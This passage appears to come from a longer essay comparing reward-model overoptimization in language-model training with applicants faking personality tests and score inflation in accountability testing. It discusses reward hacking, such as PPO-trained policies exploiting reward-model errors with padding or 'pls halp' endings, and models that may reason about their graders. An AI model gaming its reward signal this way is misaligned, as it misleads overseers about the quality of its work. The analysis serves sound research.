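They linked two of these types to the terms in their formulas. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to $d$, while the gold score initially rises more slowly, at a rate set by $\alpha$. They interpreted this difference as regressional Goodhart and attributed the $\beta$ term, which eventually pulls the gold score down, mostly to the extremal type. The formulas alone can't establish that attribution, because many causes could produce a curve of the same shape. The case for it depends on showing that noise could not produce that shape.

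### What noise alone can do

Take the model from before, in which a score $r$ is quality $q$ plus an error $e$, with both normally distributed and independent, and let the error average zero. If $\mu$ is the average quality, the expected quality of an answer with score $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \mu + \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(e)}\,(r - \mu)$$

Gao and colleagues prove this in an appendix, but psychologists have used it for about a century. It is the formula that the American psychologist Truman Kelley proposed for estimating a person's true score from a test. Van der Ark, Emons and colleagues (2026), in *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation*, write it as

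$$\hat{\tau} = \rho x + (1-\rho)\mu$$

where $x$ is the observed score, $\mu$ the group's average and $\rho$ the test's reliability. In classical test theory, reliability is the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores, which is exactly the fraction in the first formula. Substituting one for the other makes the two formulas identical. If a test has a reliability of 0.8 and an average of 100, the best estimate for someone who scores 130 is 124.

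The estimate is lower because high scores tend to include good luck. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* explains that an observed score is correlated with its error because it includes that error. The correlation is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the reliability, so it is 0.71 at a reliability of 0.5. Kelley's correction is right on average for people with a given observed score, but van der Ark and colleagues show that it is biased for individuals with extreme true scores. At a reliability of 0.5, someone whose true score is 20 points above the mean gets an estimate that averages only 10 points above the mean.

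A student's error varies from one sitting to the next, so repeated testing averages it out. A reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same answer, so its errors act as noise only across different answers. Its reliability $\rho$ is therefore the squared correlation between score and quality, which psychologists would usually treat as evidence of validity.

Now apply best-of-n. Let the reliability be 0.5 and the variance of true quality 1, so that the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning answer's score is therefore about 2.50 above average, and Kelley's formula puts its quality at half that, 1.25. The same calculation for larger n gives:

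| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in proxy score | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The proxy score overstates the improvement by a growing amount, but quality keeps rising. Anyone who knew the reliability could correct the improvement in the proxy score by halving it. *Embedded Agency* therefore calls regressional Goodhart the easiest type to beat. With normally distributed errors, noise alone never makes quality fall, so the downturn in the gold scores must have another cause.

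One possibility is heavy-tailed noise, in which extremely large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works through a case where quality is limited to a range and the errors follow a power law, which is heavy-tailed. As selection becomes stricter, average quality rises, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection. By then, almost every top score results from a huge error. In the paper's plotted example, the correlation between score and quality before selection was above 0.9999. Even a nearly perfect correlation on ordinary answers can't rule out this outcome, because the errors that cause it are too rare to affect the correlation much.

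Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved similar results for training with a KL penalty. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous reward while staying very close to its starting point and producing no better output. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without bound. They then used one open reward model to score 30,000 random strings of text and another to score 16,000 strings written by a language model. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed. However, Kwa and colleagues doubted that the errors were independent of quality.

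If errors are independent of quality, favouring high scores cannot make answers worse on average than the starting policy's, whatever the distribution of the errors, because a better answer always has at least as good a chance of a high score as a worse one. But the summaries ending in "pls halp" look a good deal worse than the starting policy's. The more likely explanation is that the errors go with bad features, such as padding or pleas for help, since favouring high scores can then make answers worse. This is the extremal type, and it supports the reading of $\beta$ that Gao and colleagues gave, though nobody in these studies measured the errors answer by answer.

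### How much data a KL budget needs

If a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers cause the downturn, more comparisons should postpone it. Gao and colleagues found that they did, but could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable improvement in quality grows roughly as

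$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The smaller of the two sets the limit. Their model contains a large pool of possible answers whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a fraction $p$ of the pool is relevant, and the policy must choose from those answers.

The proof limits the improvement in two separate ways, the first of which depends on $K$. The starting policy chooses answers without knowing their quality, so the quality of its choices follows the normal distribution. Answers far above average are so rare under this distribution that making them common requires a large KL divergence from the starting policy. If that divergence is at most $K$ nats, average quality can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

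The second limit comes from $M$, because a set of $M$ comparisons can include at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those is no better than chance. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the $2pM$ answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. To show that a policy can come close to these limits, the researchers compare every pair within a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which gives a complete ranking. They then choose the highest-ranked answer from a random subset whose size depends on $K$.

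Because of the logarithm, further optimization requires far more data. For the data to keep up with the KL budget, $\log M$ has to grow as fast as $K$. Going from 6 to 10 nats adds 4 to the logarithm, so the developer needs $e^4$, or about 55, times as many comparisons. If 100,000 were enough for 6 nats, 10 nats would take about 5.5 million. The improvement in quality would be only $\sqrt{10/6}$ times as large, an increase of about 29%.

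To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. With error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in $M$ accounted for only 57% for the smallest proxy. With random errors in about a third of the labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for about 95% to 96%.

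The evidence that improvement slows drastically as data grows is therefore strong. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy and slightly better when the labels contained errors. The experiment also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest a thousand, and some of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts. The researchers never went beyond about 8 nats or trained a policy's weights, so no one has directly tested the factor of 55 that the theory implies. PPO, which moves further for the same improvement, might need a different budget.

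The theory also explains why quality would level off, but not why it would fall. Its proxy scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, much as Kelley's formula estimates a true score from a test score. If the comparisons contain no information about an answer, it gets the average score, so the policy gains nothing by switching to it. Real reward models don't have this safeguard. In the riddle example, the proxy gave the answer "a tornado" a score of 0.90, and training will push a policy toward answers with scores like that whether or not any comparison supports them.

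The proof also assumes that whoever picks the pairs for comparison knows nothing about the answers' quality or about which prompts will come up later. This roughly holds for a fixed dataset collected before training, but not when a developer labels the trained policy's own answers, because training has already selected those answers for high scores. In that case the limit on $M$ is not guaranteed. Gao and colleagues have a separate formula for repeated rounds of labelling.

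### What a gold model leaves out

Among 30,000 answers to the sponge riddle, the one the proxy scored highest described a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge", so the pothole counts as the better answer in the experiment. Most people would disagree, but their disagreement can't affect the result because the experiment defines an answer's quality by its gold model score.

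Such errors could make the gold curves too optimistic. A proxy learns from the gold model's choices, including the mistaken ones, so a policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores. The gold score might then keep rising while people see quality decline. Like the proxy, the gold model has been checked only on answers from before the training. The gold model of Raychev and colleagues, for example, agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but they point out that this does not establish how well it judges stories written by a trained policy.

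A gold model also cannot be misled by confident wording the way a hurried rater can. Gao and colleagues name the gap between what people choose and what they want as the main limitation of their study. The same limitation applies to the experiments of Aouad and colleagues, because their noisy labels contain random errors but none that a policy could learn to cause.

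## Job applicants who fake personality tests

Personnel psychologists have long faced a similar problem. Much of the evidence that personality questionnaires predict job performance comes from employees who already had their jobs and gained nothing by scoring well. Applicants do stand to gain, and many of them change their answers to score better. These psychologists can compare scores with a real outcome, such as a supervisor's rating, rather than with a gold model's scores.

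Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. A typical item is "Once I start a project, I almost always finish it", which respondents rate on a five-point Likert scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. This item measures conscientiousness. Most research on faking concentrates on that trait because it has the most consistent link with job performance.

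### How applicants fake

When a personality test asks whether they finish projects, applicants who tend to abandon them can easily tell which answer an employer would like. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) describes four ways of giving that answer. Some applicants lie outright, and some exaggerate. Others ignore their own habits and answer as they think a good employee would. Still others present a character they intend to keep up at work, so their colleagues will see the same act.

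Tett and Simonet treat faking as a performance that depends on the product of opportunity, motivation and ability, so there is no faking if any of the three is missing. *The “g” in Faking* (Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues, 2018) later argued that a questionnaire gives everyone the opportunity and a job opening gives nearly everyone the motivation. Applicants should therefore differ mainly in how well they can fake.

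They may also switch between honesty and faking within one questionnaire. To allow for this, Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, model each answer separately. For an item that measures one trait, their model gives each possible answer $k$ a weight:

$$w_k = \alpha_S\, s_k\,\theta + \alpha_F\, f_k\,\eta + \gamma_k$$

$\theta$ is the person's level of the trait, and $\eta$ is how strongly the person leans towards answers that look good. The numbers $s_k$ order the answers from low to high, $f_k$ is how desirable answer $k$ looks, and $\gamma_k$ allows for answers that are popular with everyone. The probability of choosing $k$ is $e^{w_k}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the answers, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. An honest answer has $\alpha_F = 0$, while a purely faked one has $\alpha_S = 0$ and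 so doesn't depend on the trait. Many answers lie in between, where applicants start from the truth and edit it. An applicant who does finish her projects has no reason to fake that item, even if she fakes the next one.

### What faking does to the scores

Faking raises average scores. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored .45 standard deviations ($d$) higher on conscientiousness and .44 higher on emotional stability, but only .13 higher on openness and .11 higher on extraversion. A gap of .45 puts the average applicant at about the 67th percentile of non-applicants. For some jobs, such as sales, the order of the traits by size of gap changed substantially, which suggests that applicants inflate whichever traits they think the job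 requires.

Applicants might differ from non-applicants for reasons other than faking, such as taking the test more seriously. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, avoided this problem by combining 20 studies in which the same people answered once as applicants and once with little at stake. Their scores as applicants were moderately higher. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) gives the differences as .59 for conscientiousness and .44 for extraversion. The effect was larger in studies where people took the test as applicants first, perhaps because people who have already answered honestly are reluctant to contradict themselves.

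People can fake more than applicants usually do. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Viswesvaran and Ones looked at experiments where researchers told participants to make a good impression. When the same people answered both honestly and under that instruction, faking raised their scores for conscientiousness by .89 standard deviations and for emotional stability by .93.

Faking can change the order of applicants, because people with low scores have more room to raise them. If every applicant added the same amount, the order would stay the same and employers could ignore the inflation. Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, tested 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria, first in a voluntary survey and later in the entrance exam. Average emotional stability rose from 3.48 to 3.97 on a five-point scale, while the standard deviation fell from 0.67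 to 0.60. Hu and Connelly also found slightly less spread among applicants.

Faking also makes scores on different traits more correlated, because someone who wants to impress an employer raises several scores at once. In *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021) asked online participants to complete a questionnaire with 15 scales, once honestly and once as an ideal job candidate would. On the Likert version, a general factor accounted for 36% of the variance in the honest scores and 61% in the faked ones. The correlation between participants' honest and faked scores on the same scale averaged .32, so their rankings changed a great deal.

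Faking changes the order less among real applicants, but it can still affect who gets the job. Griffith and colleagues (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, asked people who had applied for a job to retake the same test honestly. Between 30% and 50% had inflated their scores as applicants, and the later scores would have led to substantially different hiring decisions. Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022), in *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, give an extreme example in which three applicants out of 100 fake and take all three vacancies. Every person hired then has an invalid score, although the average has hardly moved.

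Fakers also collect at the top under less extreme assumptions. Suppose that 30% of applicants fake and that each adds 1.5 standard deviations to an honest score. The average rises by 0.45 standard deviations, the same as the figure for conscientiousness in Birkeland and colleagues' analysis. Fakers make up 44% of those who score above the honest average, but 85% of those who score at least two standard deviations above it. This top group is about 11% of applicants, and their real conscientiousness averages 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. If everyone had answered honestly, the top 11% would have averaged 1.7. The employer still hires unusually conscientious people, but loses about a quarter of the test's benefit. The example probably overstates the problem, because a real questionnaire has a maximum score, which limits how much fakers can raise theirs.

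### Whether the scores still predict performance

Psychologists have argued for decades about how much faking matters in practice. Douglas, McDaniel and Snell titled their 1996 paper "The validity of non-cognitive measures decays when applicants fake". In 2003 Mueller-Hanson and colleagues gave some participants an incentive to score well and found larger prediction errors among the high scorers, who are the people an employer would hire.

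Others concluded that validity survives faking. In 1990, Leaetta Hough and colleagues reported from a large study of American soldiers that personality scales predicted performance about equally well whether or not respondents seemed to have distorted their answers. In 1996, Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss called the concern about socially desirable answers a red herring. They relied on social desirability scales, which look for improbable claims such as "I have never lied in my life". When they removed whatever the personality scores shared with these scales, the scores still predicted performance just as well.

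That argument holds only if social desirability scales measure faking. Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests and also thinks faking does little harm, disputes this. It cites research in which people who score high on impression management, one form of social desirability, are more satisfied with their lives and have more stable marriages. It concludes that the scales measure social effectiveness. If so, removing their influence would leave most of the faking in the personality scores, and Ones and colleagues' result would be weak evidence about the effects of faking.

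Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007) concluded that faking doesn't matter. They compared rejected applicants' scores with the same people's scores when they applied again six months later. According to Hogan Assessments, 95% of the applicants' scores stayed the same, 2.5% rose by more than measurement error and 2.5% fell by more than that. The equal split looks like chance, although the applicants had a strong incentive to improve their answers. The researchers summed up their view as "all faking all the time". In their theory, people always try to create a reputation, at work as well as on tests, so a test answer is valid if it matches the reputation the person earns on the job.

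However, these people were applicants both times, so their scores could have stayed steady because they faked equally. Tett and Simonet also cite two later studies in which applicants' scores rose considerably on a second attempt. One possible explanation they mention for the difference is that the applicants in the 2007 study concentrated on other tests that counted for more, such as cognitive ability tests.

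More recent meta-analyses compare how well scores predict performance with and without a job at stake. Watrin and colleagues compared current employees with applicants, using only conscientiousness scores and supervisors' ratings. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison both across unmatched studies and within matched ones. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2025) analyses 80 matched pairs of samples, 25 with real applicants and 55 with people told how to respond. The table gives the average correlations between test scores and outcomes.

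| Comparison | Low stakes | High stakes | Share of validity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watrin and colleagues, conscientiousness | .18 | .14 | 78% |
| Loy and colleagues, unmatched studies | .17 | .13 | 76% |
| Loy and colleagues, matched studies | .27 | .12 | 44% |
| Speer and colleagues, matched samples | .05 to .08 higher than high stakes | – | 64–72% |

The three high-stakes correlations are nearly the same, but estimates of what the correlation would be if everyone answered honestly range from .17 to .27. Hiring the top tenth of applicants by test score improves average performance by about 0.23 standard deviations at a correlation of .13, and would improve it by about 0.47 at .27.

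Watrin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between employees and applicants, but they had only ten samples of applicants. The 95% confidence interval for the applicants' correlation runs from .08 to .20, which is compatible with losing no validity or more than half of it. Only about 12% of the studies they found had tested real applicants and measured their performance later, as an employer would need. Among studies that measured performance later, the correlation was .16 for applicants and .14 for employees. Some of the apparent effect of faking may therefore come from the delay, since personality can change after someone starts a job.

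The matched samples are better evidence of a loss of validity. Speer and colleagues found lower validity among real applicants as well as in the experiments, including when managers' ratings were the outcome, so the effect isn't confined to the laboratory. The tests generally remained useful, however. In their critical review, *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) likewise conclude that faking reduces validity but that the scores still have meaningful predictive value. The size of the loss is still uncertain, because the matched studies differ on whether applicants' scores keep about two-thirds of their validity or less than half. Loy and colleagues recommend that employers rely on low-stakes evidence only until they have results from applicants.

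### How a faked test can still predict

Prediction can survive even if the test no longer measures the trait. Suppose that honest scores $T$ have a standard deviation of 1, and that applicants' scores, apart from a constant, are

$$X = 0.6\,T + u$$

The factor 0.6 reflects the larger increases among people with low scores, and $u$ stands for other differences in how much people fake. Suppose also that $u$ is independent of $T$ and has a variance of 0.44. The variance of $X$ is then 0.36 + 0.44 = 0.80, and its standard deviation is 0.89. The spread falls about as much as it did for emotional stability among the Austrian applicants. The correlation between applicants' scores and honest scores is 0.6/0.89, or .67. If $u$ is unrelated to job performance, a test with a validity of .20 when people answer honestly therefore has a validity of .13 when they apply for jobs.

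But if $u$ has a correlation of just .09 with performance, the validity returns to .20. An employer who looked only at the validity would think that faking had done no harm, even though less than half of the variance in the scores would come from the trait.

To test whether ability helps people fake, Geiger and colleagues asked 210 people to fake two questionnaires for each of three common jobs. They scored each person by how closely their answers matched the profile experts considered ideal for the job. People with more general knowledge, or crystallised intelligence, faked best. Reasoning ability and skill at reading emotions also helped, though less. These abilities are useful in many jobs, so Geiger and colleagues argue that they may explain some of the apparent link between personality scores and job performance.

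The effect may be weaker in real applications. Among the Austrian applicants, more intelligent people inflated their conscientiousness and emotional stability more, but intelligence, gender, age and other personality traits together explained no more than 6% of the variation in how much people faked any one trait. However, Geiger and colleagues scored how skilfully people faked, while the Austrian study measured only how far their scores moved.

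The experiment by Huber and colleagues is the clearest case of scores that still predict outcomes after their meaning has changed. On the Likert questionnaire, the average correlation between personality scores and outcomes was .15 both when people answered honestly and when they faked. When the researchers removed the general factor that ran through all the scales, the honest correlation fell to .06 and the faked one to .01. Nearly all of the faked scores' validity therefore came from the general factor, which may reflect people's ideas of a good employee. The faked scores also predicted results on a test of handling emotional situations better than the honest ones did (.27 against .16), and people could not pass that test by flattering themselves.

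The exact numbers call for caution because the job performance measures were self-reports and the researchers used the same data to choose which 23 of 120 possible relationships to average. They also tried to induce more realistic faking by offering a chance of a $10 bonus, but this raised Likert scores by only .13 standard deviations on average. The striking result therefore comes from people who were told to fake.

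Whether an employer should care about faking depends partly on what else the employer measures. Tett and Simonet give the example of a conscientiousness test for wedding planners, who must track invitations, menus and budgets. If the scores mainly reflect skill at self-presentation, the test may still predict supervisors' ratings without measuring whether the applicants are careful. Supervisors may also give high ratings to people who work hard only when they are being watched. The test and the ratings would then share an error, and the correlation between them would make the test look better than it is. An employer who already gives an intelligence test would gain little from a personality score that had become a second measure of intelligence.

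Psychologists who defend faking reply that making a good impression is part of many jobs. One gives the example of a Disney employee, who has to smile at children who step on her feet. An applicant who cannot fake a cheerful answer may be a poor choice for such a job. In support of this view, one study found that people who faked more later received higher ratings from supervisors. But another found that people who faked a conscientiousness test behaved worse at work, and results for sales jobs conflict. Either way, the faked test is invalid as a measure of conscientiousness under the causal definition of Borsboom and colleagues, because differences in conscientiousness no longer cause most of the differences in scores.

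### Whether forced-choice tests help

Test designers have tried to prevent faking by making people choose between equally attractive statements. An applicant might have to decide whether "I am a highly reliable team player" or "I am an effective problem-solver" describes her better. On a Likert scale she could agree strongly with both, but here she has to pick one, which makes it harder to raise every score.

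These forced-choice tests do reduce inflation. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) combined studies of forced-choice tests and found that scores rose by only .06 standard deviations overall when the stakes were high. The size of the increase depends on the test's design, however. In an ipsative test, a person's trait scores add up to a fixed total, so a higher score on one trait means lower scores on others. A quasi-ipsative test only partly imposes this trade-off. For conscientiousness, *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) found an increase of .49 with quasi-ipsative tests and 1.27 with ipsative ones.

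A small average increase can also hide selective faking. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, scores rose by an average of .81 on the Likert questionnaire and about .28 on the forced-choice versions when participants were instructed to fake. But on the forced-choice versions, scores for drive rose by about .6 and those for cooperativeness by .59 to .76, while scores for sensitivity fell by about .2. Participants apparently traded points on traits that seemed unimportant to employers for points on traits that seemed important.

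The reduction in inflation did not improve prediction. Under honest instructions, all three versions of the questionnaire had an average validity of .15. When people faked, the Likert version stayed at .15, while the two forced-choice versions had validities of .09 and .14. The differences were too small to be statistically reliable, but the experiment provided no evidence that forced choice protects validity. Earlier meta-analyses had found higher validity for quasi-ipsative tests than for Likert tests, and Martínez and Salgado accept that conclusion. Those analyses mostly compared different tests in different studies, so resistance to faking may not explain the difference.

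A new test format can reduce score inflation without improving validity. If it lowers every applicant's score by half a standard deviation, validity stays the same, because a correlation isn't affected by a change in the average. To restore validity, the format would have to reduce the differences in how much people fake without removing useful information. Similarly, if a developer stops a policy from writing longer summaries and its reward score falls, the drop doesn't show that the remaining differences in score reflect quality.

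### Applicants and policies compared

Best-of-n is like hiring the top scorers on a test they took when no job was at stake. Keeping the best of 100 answers is about as selective as hiring the best of 100 applicants, and corresponds to a KL divergence of 3.6 nats. Best-of-n involves no faking because the starting policy writes its answers without any influence from the reward model. The winners' scores are still too high, but Kelley's formula corrects for this if the errors are simple noise.

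PPO is a better counterpart to faking than best-of-n, because it changes the answers themselves. Even so, Gao and colleagues found similar gold scores for the two methods at equal proxy scores. In their experiments, at least, selecting answers with existing errors seems to have been about as harmful as training a policy to produce such answers more often.

Applicants get much less feedback than a policy trained with PPO. An applicant usually gets one attempt and never sees a score, so she has to guess what the employer wants. If she applies again after a rejection, she knows little more than that she didn't get the job. PPO uses a score for every answer over thousands of attempts, so it can exploit errors that no applicant would think of. The OpenAI policy, for example, ended a summary with "pls halp", which someone trying to impress a reader would be unlikely to do.

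This difference weakens one of the main reasons for expecting validity to survive. Successful fakers need knowledge and intelligence to work out what an employer wants, and those abilities also help them at work. PPO can find a flaw in the reward model by trial and error, without any such understanding, although newer models that reason about their graders may behave more like applicants. The ability to find a flaw also doesn't necessarily help a policy write a better summary. Finally, faking ability helps prediction only because applicants differ in it, whereas all the answers in a training run come from the same policy.

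Applicants also have much less freedom in their answers than a policy does. Even the most dishonest applicant can only pick the best-looking option for each item, and thousands of earlier respondents will have chosen each of those options. A policy can write almost any text, including kinds that the raters never saw. This may help explain why the correlations for applicants shrink but stay positive on average, while the reward scores of the most heavily trained OpenAI policies eventually became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

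Hiring and PPO training also differ in which comparisons matter. An employer only has to rank the applicants against one another, so equal inflation does no harm. If training added the same useless phrase to every summary, the reward model could likewise still rank the new summaries correctly against one another. But it would overrate all of them relative to the old ones, and PPO would have moved the policy towards that phrase because it raised the score. A reward model can therefore agree closely with raters on pairs of new summaries, which is the closest equivalent of validity among applicants, even though training has made the summaries worse.

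Score inflation is easier to measure in job applicants than in trained policies. Wanting a job does not make a person more conscientious, so a second test, answered honestly, shows roughly how much of the first score was inflated. A trained policy has no honest version to test. The nearest substitute is the policy before training, but training changes the policy as well as its answers, so some of the increase in reward score may be real. Only a separate measure of quality can distinguish real improvement from inflation.

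## School tests used to hold schools to account

Education researchers often have a separate measure to check school test scores against. A state may reward or punish schools according to its own test, while some of the same pupils take another test that has no consequences for anyone. If pupils have learned more mathematics, their scores should rise on both tests.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

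The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who co-wrote *Unobtrusive Measures*, proposed what he called pessimistic laws about social statistics in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979, first issued in 1976). He wrote that the more people use a statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

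That sentence, now known as Campbell's law, says that using a statistic to make decisions tends to corrupt both the statistic and the process it measures. Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Police could raise it by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the statistic wrong. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he probably hadn't committed. That corrupted justice as well as the statistic, because the burglar who confessed to the most crimes could get the lightest sentence. In the Soviet Union, nail factories with a target for total weight made only the largest nails, and factories with a target for the number of nails made only the smallest. Their production figures could be accurate even though builders couldn't get the nails they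 needed.

Campbell also described a case in Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils and earned more if the pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, then argued that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching, but that they lost their value and distorted teaching once scores became the goal. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

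The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, had made a narrower claim about monetary policy in 1975. British economists had found a stable relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates, which suggested that the central bank could control the money supply by changing interest rates. The relationship broke down in the early 1970s, when banks began competing for deposits in new ways. Goodhart concluded that such statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the familiar wording about measures and targets.

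Goodhart's claim can hold even if nobody falsifies a figure and the economy gets no worse. Applied to a reward model, it predicts that scores will stop tracking raters' preferences, whereas Campbell's second claim predicts that the answers themselves will get worse.

### A test the district had stopped using

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban school district. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers called Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published each school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools who had not prepared for it.

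They reported scores as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national average for a third-grader in spring, and each tenth of a point stands for a month of school. These are the results in mathematics for the median school:

| Test and year | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|
| Test C, 1986 | 4.25 |
| Test B, 1987 | 3.7 |
| Test B, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C, 1990 | 3.8 |

The published scores fell by half a school year after the switch and then fully recovered. But on Test C, the pupils of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. With newer national norms for Test C, closer in date to those for Test B, the gap between the two tests in 1990 grew to six months. The schools seem to have become better at Test B but not much better at mathematics. The pupils of 1990 didn't necessarily know less than those of 1986, because the old scores on Test C were probably inflated too.

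Lower effort on a test that didn't count probably explains little of the gap. Koretz and colleagues gave another group of pupils a second version of Test B, with different questions and no consequences. Those pupils' scores differed from their official results by no more than a month of schooling. The researchers couldn't rule out that practice on the official test had made up for some lost effort.

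They also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions and questions with several correct answers. Because such questions might be harder for any pupil, they calibrated the new test against Test B in two other districts. Even after that adjustment, pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on the new test than on Test B in mathematics, and 7 points lower in reading.

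The reading results were less consistent. On Test B, the median school's reading score had risen by only one month since 1987, and in 1990 it was about the same on both tests. This is roughly what would be expected if inflation builds up as scores rise, since the reading scores had barely risen.

Richard Phelps objects in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the case for score inflation depends heavily on one old quasi-experiment with an unnamed district and unnamed tests. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In the 1980s, nearly every American state reported that its pupils were above average too. Phelps blames cheating and poor test security for the rise in scores. These may explain much of the rise elsewhere, but if teachers in this district had leaked the questions, pupils should have done noticeably worse on the second version of Test B.

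### Kentucky and Texas

Later studies looked at whole states, using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) for comparison. The federal government gives this test to samples of pupils across the country, and no school gains or loses by the results. Each pupil answers only a fraction of the questions, so NAEP can cover far more material than an ordinary test.

Kentucky introduced its own test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), as part of a broad school reform. According to Education Week (1994), its average index across five subjects rose in a single year from 26.4 to 33.2 in fourth grade and from 27.9 to 38.4 in twelfth grade. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether such gains were real by comparing them with results on NAEP and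 on the ACT, a college admission test.

Koretz told Education Week (2008) that between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but slipped slightly on NAEP. He had expected the two to move more or less together, and he called the gains on KIRIS, the state test, "bogus". Kentucky's ACT scores stayed flat through the 1990s, according to a critical Hoover Institution account of the reform. The ACT is weaker evidence than NAEP because most pupils who take it are considering college.

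*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. Reading may have improved later, however. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, and *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the increase remained after a researcher allowed for pupils left out of the 1998 sample.

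In Texas, reading scores rose much more on the state test than on NAEP. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-graders in 1994 with those in 1998. White pupils' scores rose by .31 standard deviations on the state test and .13 on NAEP. Gains for black and Hispanic pupils were as high as .49 on the state test, while NAEP showed a gain of .15 for pupils of colour. About two-fifths of white pupils' improvement therefore carried over to NAEP, and about a third of the largest gains. Even the NAEP gains may have had other causes, because reading scores were rising nationally. The state results also suggested that racial gaps were narrowing, but the NAEP reading results did not support this.

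The discrepancy persists but is smaller in more recent data. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, compared state tests with NAEP nationwide between 2009 and 2024, leaving out periods when a state changed its test. Over an average two-year period, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations while NAEP scores stayed almost level. Two earlier studies of selected states put the difference at 0.08.

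### How scores rise without learning

*Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) argues that the usual ways of validating a test are inadequate for score gains made when the stakes are high, and classifies types of test preparation by their likely effects. More teaching time, harder work and better teaching produce real gains, while cheating produces none. The effects of shifting time towards tested material, or of coaching pupils on the details of the test, depend on what pupils learn and what they give up.

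Suppose the curriculum has 100 equally important topics, pupils have mastered half of them, and the test always draws on the same 40. If teachers move time to those 40, mastery might rise from 50% to 65% on the tested topics and fall from 50% to 45% on the others. The test score rises by 15 points, but mastery of the whole curriculum rises by only 3, from 50% to 53%. If mastery of the untested topics fell to 40%, mastery of the whole curriculum would stay at 50%, and the score would still be 15 points higher.

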